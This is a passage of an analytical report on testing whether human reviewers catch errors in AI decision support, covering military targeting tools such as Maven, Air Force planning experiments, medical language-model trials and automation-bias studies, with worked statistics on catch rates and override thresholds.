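Hazard analysis starts with the harms a system could cause and works back to the conditions that might lead to them. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a version for systems in which people work with AI. The analyst draws a diagram of what the person and the software each do, marks every point where information passes between them, and asks a standard set of questions at each point, such as whether a small change in the input could greatly change the output. The analyst uses the answers to identify specific failures, then traces the causes and effects of each one through the diagram.

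Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary tool that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The example draws on a 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. They find that the tool's recommendation might keep changing or take too long to understand. A controller who often gets such advice may start to ignore it, or may follow it without understanding it. Testers can then try specific cases, such as an unplanned landing during the busiest hour. Larwood and colleagues do not test whether their method finds more failures than other methods.

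Testers can also keep a scenario library, a collection of past accidents, near misses and invented cases that they rerun on every new version. The library covers only what somebody has already seen or imagined, but testers can add variety with little effort by altering ordinary cases.

| Condition | How testers can produce it | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | Add blur, noise or artificial snow to pictures with known answers | How fast accuracy falls, and whether confidence falls with it |
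| Spoofed sensor | Set up decoys, or feed in a false position | Whether another source contradicts the false one |
| Missing data | Remove a blood test or a camera feed | Whether the user gets a warning or an ordinary-looking score |
| Lost communications | Cut the link to the reviewer | Whether the case waits, goes to someone else or proceeds without review |
| Time pressure | Halve the time available, or double the number of cases | Which checks people drop first |

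Specialists can find some failures only by working together. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two separate reviews. The security team looks for familiar software weaknesses, and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group notices that an enemy could cause a dangerous manoeuvre by feeding the robot's sensors subtly altered data.

### The model, the trigger and the mechanism

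A test result means little unless the testers say which part of the system they tested. On a hospital ward, for example, a test of the model checks whether patients who will deteriorate get high scores. A test of the trigger checks whether an alert goes out for the patients a nurse ought to see. A test of the full mechanism checks whether the nurse receives the alert in time, understands it and acts.

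Even if a model's scores are accurate, the alert system can miss patients who may need review. For example, if the software calculates no score when a blood test is missing, a patient whose sample was lost will never set off an alert. The hospital could fix this by treating a missing score as a reason for review.

Triggers can also be unstable. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that turns green above 50% and red otherwise. If a patient's risk moves back and forth between 49% and 51%, an alert with a single 50% cut-off will keep starting and stopping. The usual remedy, called hysteresis, is to use two cut-offs, so that the alert starts at, say, 52% and stops only below 48%. However, a patient whose risk rises to 51% and stays there will then set off no alert.

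Official approval may cover only the model. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, runs a programme to accredit such models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reports that the agency had written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, including Maven's. Accreditation can give a commander some confidence in the software's detections, but a tired analyst might still approve a wrong one.

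### One test from start to finish

Suppose an armed force uses software to label vehicles in aerial pictures. If the software's confidence in a label is below 0.80, it sends the picture to an analyst, who has ten minutes to correct the label. The force's acceptance threshold for the whole mechanism is that tests must show, with 95% confidence, that it stops at least 80% of wrong labels in time. The mechanism must meet this threshold separately in expected conditions and in edge cases. The numbers in this example are invented.

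The testers first assemble 4,000 pictures with known answers. The software labels 200 of them (5%) wrongly, which is about the error rate the force expects in practice. If half the labels were wrong, the analysts would soon become more suspicious than they are at work. Half of the 200 errors come from expected conditions and half from edge cases such as snow, decoys and a new camera angle.

The test should use errors that the software itself makes. If a tester changes a correct label by hand, the confidence value next to it belongs to the original answer, so the tester learns nothing about the trigger. Hand-made errors are still useful for testing the analysts alone.

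The analysts then work through the pictures over two weeks of normal shifts. They know the test includes errors, but not how many or where. A separate team keeps the test cases away from live operations so no planted error can lead to an attack. For each picture, the system logs whether the trigger fired, who opened the case, what other information that person consulted, what they decided and when.

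| Stage | Expected conditions | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the test | 100 | 100 |
| The trigger fires | 95 | 40 |
| An analyst opens the case in time | 93 | 34 |
| The analyst recognises the error | 90 | 27 |
| The analyst corrects the label within ten minutes | 88 | 24 |

By the method of the previous section, the mechanism must stop at least 87 of 100 errors to show with 95% confidence that it stops at least 80% of them. It stopped 88 in expected conditions, which passes, but only 24 in edge cases. The table shows that the main thing to fix in edge cases is the trigger, which never fired for 60 of the 100 errors. Even perfect analysts could therefore have stopped only 40. Analysts also did worse in edge cases, correcting 71% of the errors they opened in time, compared with 95% in expected conditions.

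The log should cover correct labels too. If the trigger also sent 760 of the 3,800 correct labels for review, the analysts had 895 cases to check, of which only 135 were wrong. A more sensitive trigger would give them more cases to check, and they might also change some correct labels to wrong ones. Once the force has these figures, it can repeat the test with one analyst absent or the communications link cut.

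### How accurate is Maven?

According to the most widely quoted figures for military image recognition, Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the analysts worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps, that Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and that the system's success rate drops elsewhere. Military Times reports that the rate falls below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, and traces the numbers to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

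The figures are therefore at least two years old, although Military Times repeated them in the present tense in 2026. Neither account gives the number of pictures or the mix of objects, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. Neither gives a figure for human analysts in bad weather. Analysts probably do worse in snow too, so comparing Maven's 30% in snow with their 84% overall would be unfair.

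An even older result comes from Somalia, where, according to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early use by special operators. That figure is the share of alerts that were false, whereas the 60% appears to be the share of objects that Maven identified correctly, so the two do not form a trend. Kraus also describes a raid in which the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. A tool with poor average accuracy may still catch people's errors, provided someone checks its alerts, many of which will be false.

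Maven has very likely improved since. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* states that the agency has raised the accuracy of its models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. It gives no numbers or conditions, so a buyer who requires 85% accuracy in snow could not tell from it whether Maven passes. All these figures also describe the model without a human reviewer. Kraus quotes an officer who quickly agreed with one Maven conclusion after another, "Accept. Accept. Accept." Only a test that included known errors could show whether a reviewer working this way would catch them.

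### Air Force planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on a different task, planning, in a series of experiments called DASH. It found in the first experiment, in 2025, that software sped up planning about sevenfold with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, that July, teams of developers had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes.

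Some of the software's plans would not have worked. For example, Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks reasonable to anyone who does not check the weather. Claude blamed the short development time, which left no room to build in checks.

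The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favourable account. It reports that the software was as accurate as people and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. The two accounts are compatible, since people also make plans that would fail. But the same error rate is harder to manage when there are more plans to check. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, each problem would have about 90 bad options, and a planner who spent one minute on each option would need five hours to check all 300.

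*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, in September 2025, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than a minute.

Several features of the experiment favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them one hour to solve unfamiliar problems. One participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data beforehand. The 97% also comes from the best of several tools, and picking a winner after the test tends to overstate its performance. Neither account gives the number of plans,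 so the size of that effect is unknown. Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is unlikely to be all luck, and people in war will also face unfamiliar problems under stress.

The result does not show that developers had fixed the earlier weather problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. A tool that ignored cloud when choosing a sensor might still have scored 97%. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

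Breaking Defense (2026) reports a less favourable case, in which an Army brigade did not find AI software helpful for devising courses of action. The software did help the brigade send out a warning order in under half an hour, which left more time for war-gaming, a way of looking for flaws in a plan before using it.

In May 2026, the Air Force joined three AI functions into one workflow. The first identified what could be done about a target, the second matched capabilities to it and the third built the plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), a captain recalls that one tasking had taken 50 minutes to an hour, and that the team completed five or six with the tool. Ohlund said the data analysis was still going on. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* says participants stress-tested the software's logic and reported its limits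 to developers sitting behind them. Neither account gives an error rate. Error rates matter more when tools depend on one another. If each of three steps is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 86% of the time.

The next experiment took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). It was closer to a proper test of edge cases. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the organisers compared runs with and without the vendors' tools, and that the scenarios reflected real-time changes in the rules of engagement. A plan that was lawful when the software wrote it could therefore become unlawful before anyone carried it out. Henley gives no figures for how often the tools or the crews detected this. None of these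 published accounts reports a test that planted known errors and counted how many the operators caught, so the experiments are better evidence about the speed of planning than about human intervention.

### Medical language models on altered cases

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues tested six language models on 68 multiple-choice medical questions, then replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers" and tested them again. A model that worked out the diagnosis from the symptoms should have chosen the new option. Accuracy fell for all six models, by between 9 and 38 percentage points. The smallest drop amounts to only six questions, and part of the effect may come from the new option's awkward wording. The models are also much less capable than today's. But a hospital could run the same test at little cost on any model it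 plans to buy.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the advice ChatGPT Health gives patients in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In 52% of the emergencies, the software recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. Because each case appears 16 times, the 960 answers are not independent trials.

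The same study also tested the trigger for the crisis message that the software is supposed to show when a user may be suicidal. The message appeared more reliably when the patient mentioned no particular method of suicide than when the patient described one, which is the reverse of what a clinician would want. Testing only the quality of the medical advice would not have revealed this.

### Errors made with high confidence

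In the worked example, the trigger failed in edge cases because it relied on the software's own confidence. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a real case from 2021 in which that kind of confidence was far too high. An experimental program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. On this data, the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data.

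Suppose 100 pictures each have a confidence of 0.90 and the software is right about 25 of them. A rule that refers every picture below 0.80 to an analyst would refer none, and all 75 errors would go through. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 would refer all 100, leaving the analyst to do the whole job. No cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, because the confidence is the same for both. Simpson gave only rounded figures for one program and did not give the number of pictures, but the software's confidence was clearly too high.

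The usual way of calculating confidence helps explain this. Many classifiers give each label a raw score and then compare the scores. With two labels, A and B, whose raw scores are a and b, the confidence in A is

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

If score a is 3 points higher than score b, the confidence is about 95%, whatever the picture shows. The formula only compares the scores for the labels the software can assign. If those labels are "missile launcher" and "lorry", a farm machine with a long raised arm could score much higher for the first than for the second, and the calculation would not take into account that the software was never trained on farm machines.

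Low confidence was a useful warning in the steel inspection test, but not in Doku's film ratings after people's tastes had changed. A force that tests its low-confidence trigger only on familiar pictures may therefore wrongly conclude that it will work in a new theatre of war.

### Catching what confidence misses

One remedy is a separate detector for unfamiliar input. It might measure how much a new picture differs from the training pictures, or run several copies of the model and refer the case to a person when they disagree. Disagreement worked better than the original confidence measure on Doku's film ratings, but copies trained on the same desert pictures could all make the same mistake in snow.

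Detectors can also fail. Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to estimate how probable a picture was in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were absent from their training data, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. Larwood and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to detect when a system has reached the edge of its design conditions. They suggest adding a safety margin by designing the system for somewhat worse conditions than its users expect. A detector needs its own acceptance test, using kinds of unfamiliar input that its developers did not use to build it.

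Checking a system's output against a second data source works however confident the software is, but only if that source is current and independent. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that after a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, some targeting experts proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. This is still a proposal, and no error rate has been published for it. A similar check could compare a weapon's sensor with the weather report, which might have caught the infrared error in the second Air Force experiment.

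In the mechanism test, 60 of the 100 edge-case errors did not fire the trigger, and analysts stopped 24 of the 40 that did. If such a check flagged 30 of those 60 errors and analysts stopped the same share of them, they would stop 18 more. The total would be 42 out of 100, still far short of 80%.

The force could instead forbid the tool's use in conditions where it has not passed. On Maven's reported figures, if a fifth of the pictures came from bad conditions, where accuracy was 30%, the overall rate of 60% would imply about 68% in the rest. Restricting the tool to good conditions would then raise its accuracy from 60% to about 68%, still well below the analysts' 84%. Analysts would also lose the tool in bad weather, when they may most want help.

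Limiting where and when a system is used can make its remaining errors less harmful. Manson has heard people argue that less accurate algorithms could be used at sea. If a war has begun and civilian ships have had time to leave a marked area, software that can detect a vessel but not identify it may be good enough. The argument was made for autonomous weapons, but it applies equally to a tool that recommends targets. It depends on whether the civilians have actually left, and Manson adds that a force would have to be very careful about its own ships. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, similarly says in Military Times that automatic targeting is effective in large offensives against targets that are not camouflaged, but that on his own front it captures less than half of them.

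Neither of these practitioners' judgements is backed by a trial comparing errors inside and outside the limits. Testers can check a hard limit directly, unlike a confidence threshold, by moving the system across the boundary or past the permitted hour and seeing whether it stops. They should also repeat the boundary test with a false position signal, because the system will keep running outside the area if the signal places it inside.

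## Experiments on the people who must intervene

Whether a person will stop a system when it is wrong depends on what that person sees, knows and expects. Researchers usually study this by giving participants a set of outputs that includes known errors, then counting how many errors the participants catch and how many correct outputs they override.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute asked people to classify 60 pictures of tissue by the balance of dark and light cells. One group saw a recommendation from a fictitious AI with each picture. The recommendation was right for 50 pictures and wrong for the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. Another group saw the same pictures without recommendations. The second group is needed because people misclassify some pictures even without bad advice, so only the first group's extra mistakes are evidence of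 automation bias.

Researchers also need correct answers that other experts accept. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* simulated intensive care with a mannequin and an experimenter playing the nurse, and included both safe and unsafe AI advice. In a pilot with other doctors, the results matched the designers' safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time. In the remaining cases, a participant who "missed" an error might have held a different medical opinion.

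### Ability and readiness to override

A reviewer who rejects every output catches every error, so a catch rate means little without the rate of wrong overrides. Signal detection theory combines the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong.

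The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer overrides any output that looks more suspicious than her personal cut-off. If H is the share of wrong outputs she overrides and F is the share of correct outputs she overrides, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

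c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The first measure, d′, is her ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and it is zero if she cannot tell them apart. The second, c, is her reluctance to override.

Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Overriding a wrong output corrects it, and overriding a correct one creates a new error.

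| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct outputs overridden (of 900) | d′ | c | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 180 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 200 |
| Ben | 52 | 45 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 93 |
| Carla | 80 | 450 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 470 |

Anna and Ben are equally able, but Ben is more reluctant to override. Carla catches as many errors as Anna only because she overrides half of the correct outputs. Anna catches 80% of the errors, but her needless overrides bring the total number of errors to twice what it would be without review. If a missed error counts as 9 and a needless override as 1, she is still a better choice than Ben or no review, because her errors add up to 360, compared with 477 for Ben and 900 without review.

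An organisation can change how readily a reviewer intervenes by telling her which mistake is worse. Improving her ability to recognise errors takes better information, more time or more knowledge of the subject. If an experiment reports only the errors caught, readers cannot tell whether readiness or ability has changed.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

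| Readers' experience | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the group averages. It counts a right category after a wrong suggestion as a caught error, and a wrong category after a right suggestion as a wrong override. On this measure, the inexperienced readers caught about 20% of the wrong suggestions and wrongly overrode about 20% of the right ones, so their review did not distinguish between the two. The calculation somewhat understates their ability to spot errors, because it gives no credit to a reader who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category.

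Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The figures also compare readings made with wrong suggestions to those made with right ones, not to unaided readings, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the readers.

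In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking also recorded slightly fewer fixations on these cases, 0.44 a second with AI compared with 0.47 without.

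On 14 harmless cases that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Had they obeyed the software, they would have done worse on these cases. The readers flagged fewer cases in both groups, which looks more like a general drop in their readiness to flag than obedience. The AI round always came second, so something other than the AI might have made them more cautious about flagging.

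Taib and colleagues conclude that thresholds for AI-assisted reading should allow for this effect. Suppose software catches 80 of 100 cancers and readers accept all of its correct marks. If readers also find 71% of the other 20, the total is about 94. If the absence of software marks reduces that share to 39%, the total is about 88. A hospital that chose its cut-off using the unaided figure of 71% would overestimate the number of cancers found by about six.

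Experience gave stronger protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the software raised false alarms, inexperienced readers called only 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. The very experienced readers stayed at 63%. With three readers and ten such scans in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

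An experiment's findings also depend on which outcome it records. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested how trainee radiologists responded to misleading risk estimates. When they still chose the right category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. An experiment that recorded only the category would have counted those cases as successes.

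### Physicians given faulty language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

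Physicians offered the faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if the other three were unaffected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the loss was probably larger still among physicians who read the bad advice.

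A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

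The benefit could be very small, given the interval. The trial also tested the general figure and the light together, so we can't tell from it which one helped. The light was probably more useful, because it gave physicians new information about the particular case. It is an automatic cross-check, and it would fail if the three models made the same mistake as the first model.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI's error from their patients' outcomes. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or slightly sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The doctors saw each outcome immediately.

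The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At these rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, only because more of the first group got the drug. The label therefore seemed to predict recovery. Asked afterwards to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, the doctors gave it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. To discover that the label made no difference to the drug's effect, they would have had to compare the two labels separately among treated and untreated patients. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and the doctors did not realise this.

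### Aircraft identification by cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants checked an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. Over-reliance on the AI was greatest among people who knew a little about AI, and lower among those who knew more.

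In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

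Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public (6.5% versus 11.6% on average). Cadets did so more often when the source was well tested (8.5%) than when it was not (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and that military education may be one reason.

Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, which makes the effect of training even harder to isolate.

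The cadets are the closest group to serving officers in these experiments, but they had not yet held a command. Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how armed forces interact with AI as limited. They also warn about the opposite error, rejecting good output, and cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

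### People and software combined

Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when the software is wrong, but not what people gain when it is right. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, cover both.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as most decision support does.

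The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination was worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. When it was to identify birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

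This is a problem for human oversight, since organisations often buy software because it outperforms their staff. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may widen the gap between software and physicians.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Again, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

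Neither average shows how well a particular safeguard will work, because results varied widely between experiments and the newer analysis mixes measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality. The comparison with "the better of the two" also slightly favours the single performer because, as with the best Air Force planning tool, the researchers picked the winner after seeing the results. A hospital legally required to keep a doctor in charge may care more about the comparison with doctors alone, where the results are favourable.

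### What changes performance

Results agree that people miss more problems when problems are rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, who says that missed cancers become more frequent as prevalence falls. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Part of this is rational. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and a share p of outputs is wrong, the best value of c is

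ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′.

A reviewer as able as Anna should then catch only about 32% of errors when one output in ten is wrong, and about 3% when one in a hundred is. Further overrides would spoil more correct outputs than they would fix wrong ones. A higher catch rate is justified only if missed errors are given more weight or the reviewer is more able.

Critics often point out that experiments use unrealistically high error rates, from 30% to 50% in several of those above. This exaggerates the total number of mistakes. It may also exaggerate the share that reviewers catch, because frequent errors make them more alert, an effect the vehicle-labelling example allowed for. Subtle planted errors could instead lower that share. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises a similar concern about software that sorts scans by risk, because a list with more cancers than usual may subconsciously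 change a radiologist's standard for flagging one.

Evidence on time pressure and workload is consistent but more limited. In the aircraft task, the harder rounds combined changes in time with hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unclear. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), a researcher's opinion article, argues that productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, says that there can be more systems needing supervision than people can handle, in which case limits set beforehand may be the only feasible form of control.

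Many people recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, but the direct evidence that this helps is weak. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms, with 30% of the AI's suggestions altered by one category. When the altered suggestion came first, readers followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When it came after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (34%). The difference of four cases could easily be due to chance. Pesapane still favours a written record of an unaided first reading, which would at least let a hospital see which answers readers changed after seeing the AI's.

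Results on explanations conflict. In the same experiment, heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both figures, to 18% and 17%, but the heatmaps always came in the last round, so practice may have contributed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations or confidence scores. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but this was an exploratory comparison between experiments. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that may explain some of the disagreement. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided. A radiologist can check a marked spot at a glance, but may need as much thought to check a paragraph about a diagnosis as to make the diagnosis.

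Sterz and colleagues conclude in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that training has not produced consistent results either. The 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course might still have reduced the damage. A simple warning may help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), an experiment with 175 students, a warning reduced how far they took on the AI's bias. It is unclear whether this effect would last through a year of mostly correct outputs.

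The doctors in the drug experiment saw every outcome and still misjudged the labels. But the experiment covered only one kind of feedback in one artificial task, and the doctors' own choices distorted that feedback. Telling reviewers directly which of their decisions were wrong might work better, but an organisation can do that only after someone has established the right answers.

### Testing whether oversight complies with the law

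The EU AI Act requires providers to make human oversight of high-risk systems effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check this. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment in which people oversee the system for a set time, and record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

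The checklist is cheap and easy to repeat. But every physician in the Pakistani trial, including those the faulty advice misled, would have passed an item on training in the limits of AI. Langer and colleagues also note that the possible items are endless, from the skills an overseer needs to the maximum length of a shift.

Experiments measure whether people intervene when they should, but running them requires specialists, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes. The vehicle-labelling example used 100 wrong labels in each set of conditions. If 5% of outputs are wrong, reviewers must check 2,000 outputs, on average, to encounter 100 errors, which takes about 67 hours at two minutes per output. Several reviewers would have to share the work, because 100 decisions by one person are weak evidence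 of how her colleagues would perform.

There is also no agreed pass mark. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its own after the fact as the best available. They suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong, so it would be safer to require an experiment wherever a missed error would cause severe harm. The pass mark should include both a minimum catch rate and a maximum rate of wrong overrides. Otherwise, a company could pass by telling its reviewers to reject nearly everything.

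Some oversight duties have no set of correct answers against which to check the overseer's decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses hiring software that invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which may signal unfairness, but the overseer or her supervisor often has to decide whether it does. If the overseer accepts the list, a court would struggle to establish whether she deferred to the software or made a defensible judgement of her own.

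### Two readings of the evidence

A pessimistic reading is that human review is an unreliable safeguard. Experienced radiologists and trained physicians accept wrong advice, and reviewers add least where the software is better than they are. Getting advice from a colleague instead of a machine may not help. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The West Point cadets also changed their answers about equally often for both sources.

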